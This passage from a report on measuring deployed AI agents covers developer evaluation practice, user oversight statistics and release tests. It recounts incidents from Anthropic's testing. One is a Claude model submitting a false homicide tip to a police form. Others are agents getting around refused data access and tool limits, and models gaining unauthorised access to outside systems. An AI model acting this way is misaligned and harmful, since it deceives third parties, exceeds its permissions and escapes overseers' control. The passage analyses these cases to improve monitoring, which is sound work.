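This is a study of one agent by the team that runs it. Two Claude models agreed well on the labels Ren and Ahn kept, but nobody compared those labels with human judgments. The rules for technical failures found only a third of the failures the judges found, so the rates at all levels may be too low.

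### What developers measure

SharpInsight's evaluation is unusually elaborate. Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or pilot use and surveyed practitioners about 86 others. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark for their agent and relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare the results of giving different versions to different users.

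In the survey, 74% of respondents used human reviewers to check their agent's work, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used fixed rules. Only 31 people answered this question, so the 74% has a margin of error of about 15 points. Every interviewed team with an LLM judge also used human reviewers. Some teams sent experts the answers with low confidence scores, along with a random sample of the rest. The random sample can reveal mistakes that the judge scored with high confidence.

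Developers were less concerned about cost and latency than the benchmarks in earlier sections might suggest. Two-thirds of respondents could accept response times of minutes or longer, and interviewed teams described the cost of running a model as negligible compared with the cost of the experts it assisted. Teams commonly measured productivity by comparing the agent's completion time with the alternative's, which is easy to calculate but leaves out errors discovered later.

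The surveyed teams' main difficulty was reliability, which they managed by restricting the agent. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Teams also limited agents to read-only access and required human approval for important steps. Many respondents came from the researchers' own networks, and agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so these figures better describe how careful teams worked at the time than the whole industry today.

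### How much freedom users give agents

Claude Code's users gave it more freedom over time. Anthropic found that the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without case-by-case approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

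Anthropic interprets this as a change in supervision, from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. The data fit that interpretation, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. A company that counted every interruption as a failure would conclude that its agent performed worst for its most experienced users.

Anthropic also had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls from its public API. About 80% came from agents with some safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. These figures probably overstate supervision, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, and some of the calls came from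 tests.

### Three incidents and the metrics that could have revealed them

Some of the best-documented accidents happened while Anthropic was testing its own agents. They resemble accidents in ordinary use because the agents acted on real websites and systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several, which the company says had minimal real-world impact.

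On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the agent used the site's form to report seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not forms in general.

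A success score would probably not have caught the false tip, since submitting the form completed the kind of task the agent was supposed to invent. The tool call executed, and a check based only on the written instructions might have found no violation. A judge that compared the agent's message with the page could have detected the invented sighting after the run. An alert for any submission to an outside website could have stopped the tip before it was sent. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it from Anthropic in October. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so no investigator received it.

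In other cases, agents worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. These cases complicate robustness metrics, which credit an agent for trying another source when a tool fails. An evaluator has to distinguish a technical fault from a refusal. The warning sign would be an agent trying to reach data another way after its request was refused, and a monitor could detect this at the second attempt.

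Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The simplest useful metric is the number of connections to public internet addresses, which should be zero in an offline test. An automatic alert could have stopped each run at its first connection.

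Anthropic instead searched its logs afterwards. A scan of about 141,000 logs found three of the cases but left out a group of runs that also had internet access. The fourth case, from January, was discovered in August. The company then searched about 481 million logs for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged logs. It found no other cases as severe. Four cases in 481 million would be a misleading incident rate, because most of those runs may have had no chance to cause such an incident. Pan, Hong and Xie note that calculating a rate from incident counts requires a record of exposure, which here would be the number of runs with internet access.

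### Turning measurements into decisions

The simplest way to act on a metric is to set a hard limit that the scaffold or tool enforces. Limits on steps and spending cap what a loop can cost, but they can stop a run at a bad moment. A limit of ten tool calls would end run B just after the unauthorised refund and before the agent confirmed it. A refund tool that refuses to run until `verify_identity` has succeeded would prevent the violation however many steps the agent took.

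Software can't enforce every rule this way, so companies also set minimum scores for new versions. An agent with no violations in 300 test runs may still have a violation rate of up to 1% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs), which in a busy shop could mean skipped identity checks every day.

Ren and Ahn designed a release test in which a new version may not break any absolute rule or get significantly worse on any other measure. To see how often it would raise false alarms, they randomly split SharpInsight's users into two groups 4,000 times and compared the groups on seven metrics. Both groups had used the same agent, but a standard statistical test found at least one statistically significant difference in 98% of the splits. That test treated every turn as independent, although a few heavy users could shift the results. After Ren and Ahn corrected for this and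 adjusted the thresholds, the false alarm rate fell to 4.5%.

The corrected test is much less sensitive. It has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate of 3.2 percentage points, from 3.6% to 6.8%. For repeated requests, the rise must be 18.1 points to have the same chance of detection. A small company may therefore release a noticeably worse agent without the test detecting the change. Ren and Ahn have not yet used the test on a real release.

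A company can also combine its metrics into a weighted score, as PARADISE did for dialogue systems. For example, a shop could use such a score to compare two versions of its refund agent.

| Measure | Weight | Current version | New version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cost score (higher is cheaper) | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Share of refunds with an identity check | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
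| Weighted score | | 0.84 | 0.89 |

The new version wins even though it skips one identity check in ten. Weighting identity checks more heavily could reverse the result, but a large enough saving could still offset some skipped checks. A minimum of 1.00 for identity checks would rule out the new version no matter how much it saved.

Ren and Ahn report their measures side by side, partly because of an argument from economics. In 1991, Holmström and Milgrom considered a worker who divides effort between two tasks when the employer can measure only one. If the tasks are equally tiring and the employer pays only for measured output, a worker who wants to earn more has a reason to neglect the unmeasured task. An employer who needs both tasks done may do better to pay a fixed wage.

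Latency and token counts are much easier to measure than contradictions in a long report. If a development team's success depends on a score made up mostly of things that are easy to measure, the team has a reason to work on speed and neglect the contradictions. Training an agent on such a score can have a similar effect, even if nobody intends it.

Reporting measures separately reduces this pressure, but someone still has to decide whether a cheaper agent with more repeated requests is an improvement. A team that decides after seeing the results can emphasise whichever measure favours its new version. The company can prevent this by deciding before the test which measures have a fixed minimum and how much extra cost it would accept for a given gain in success.
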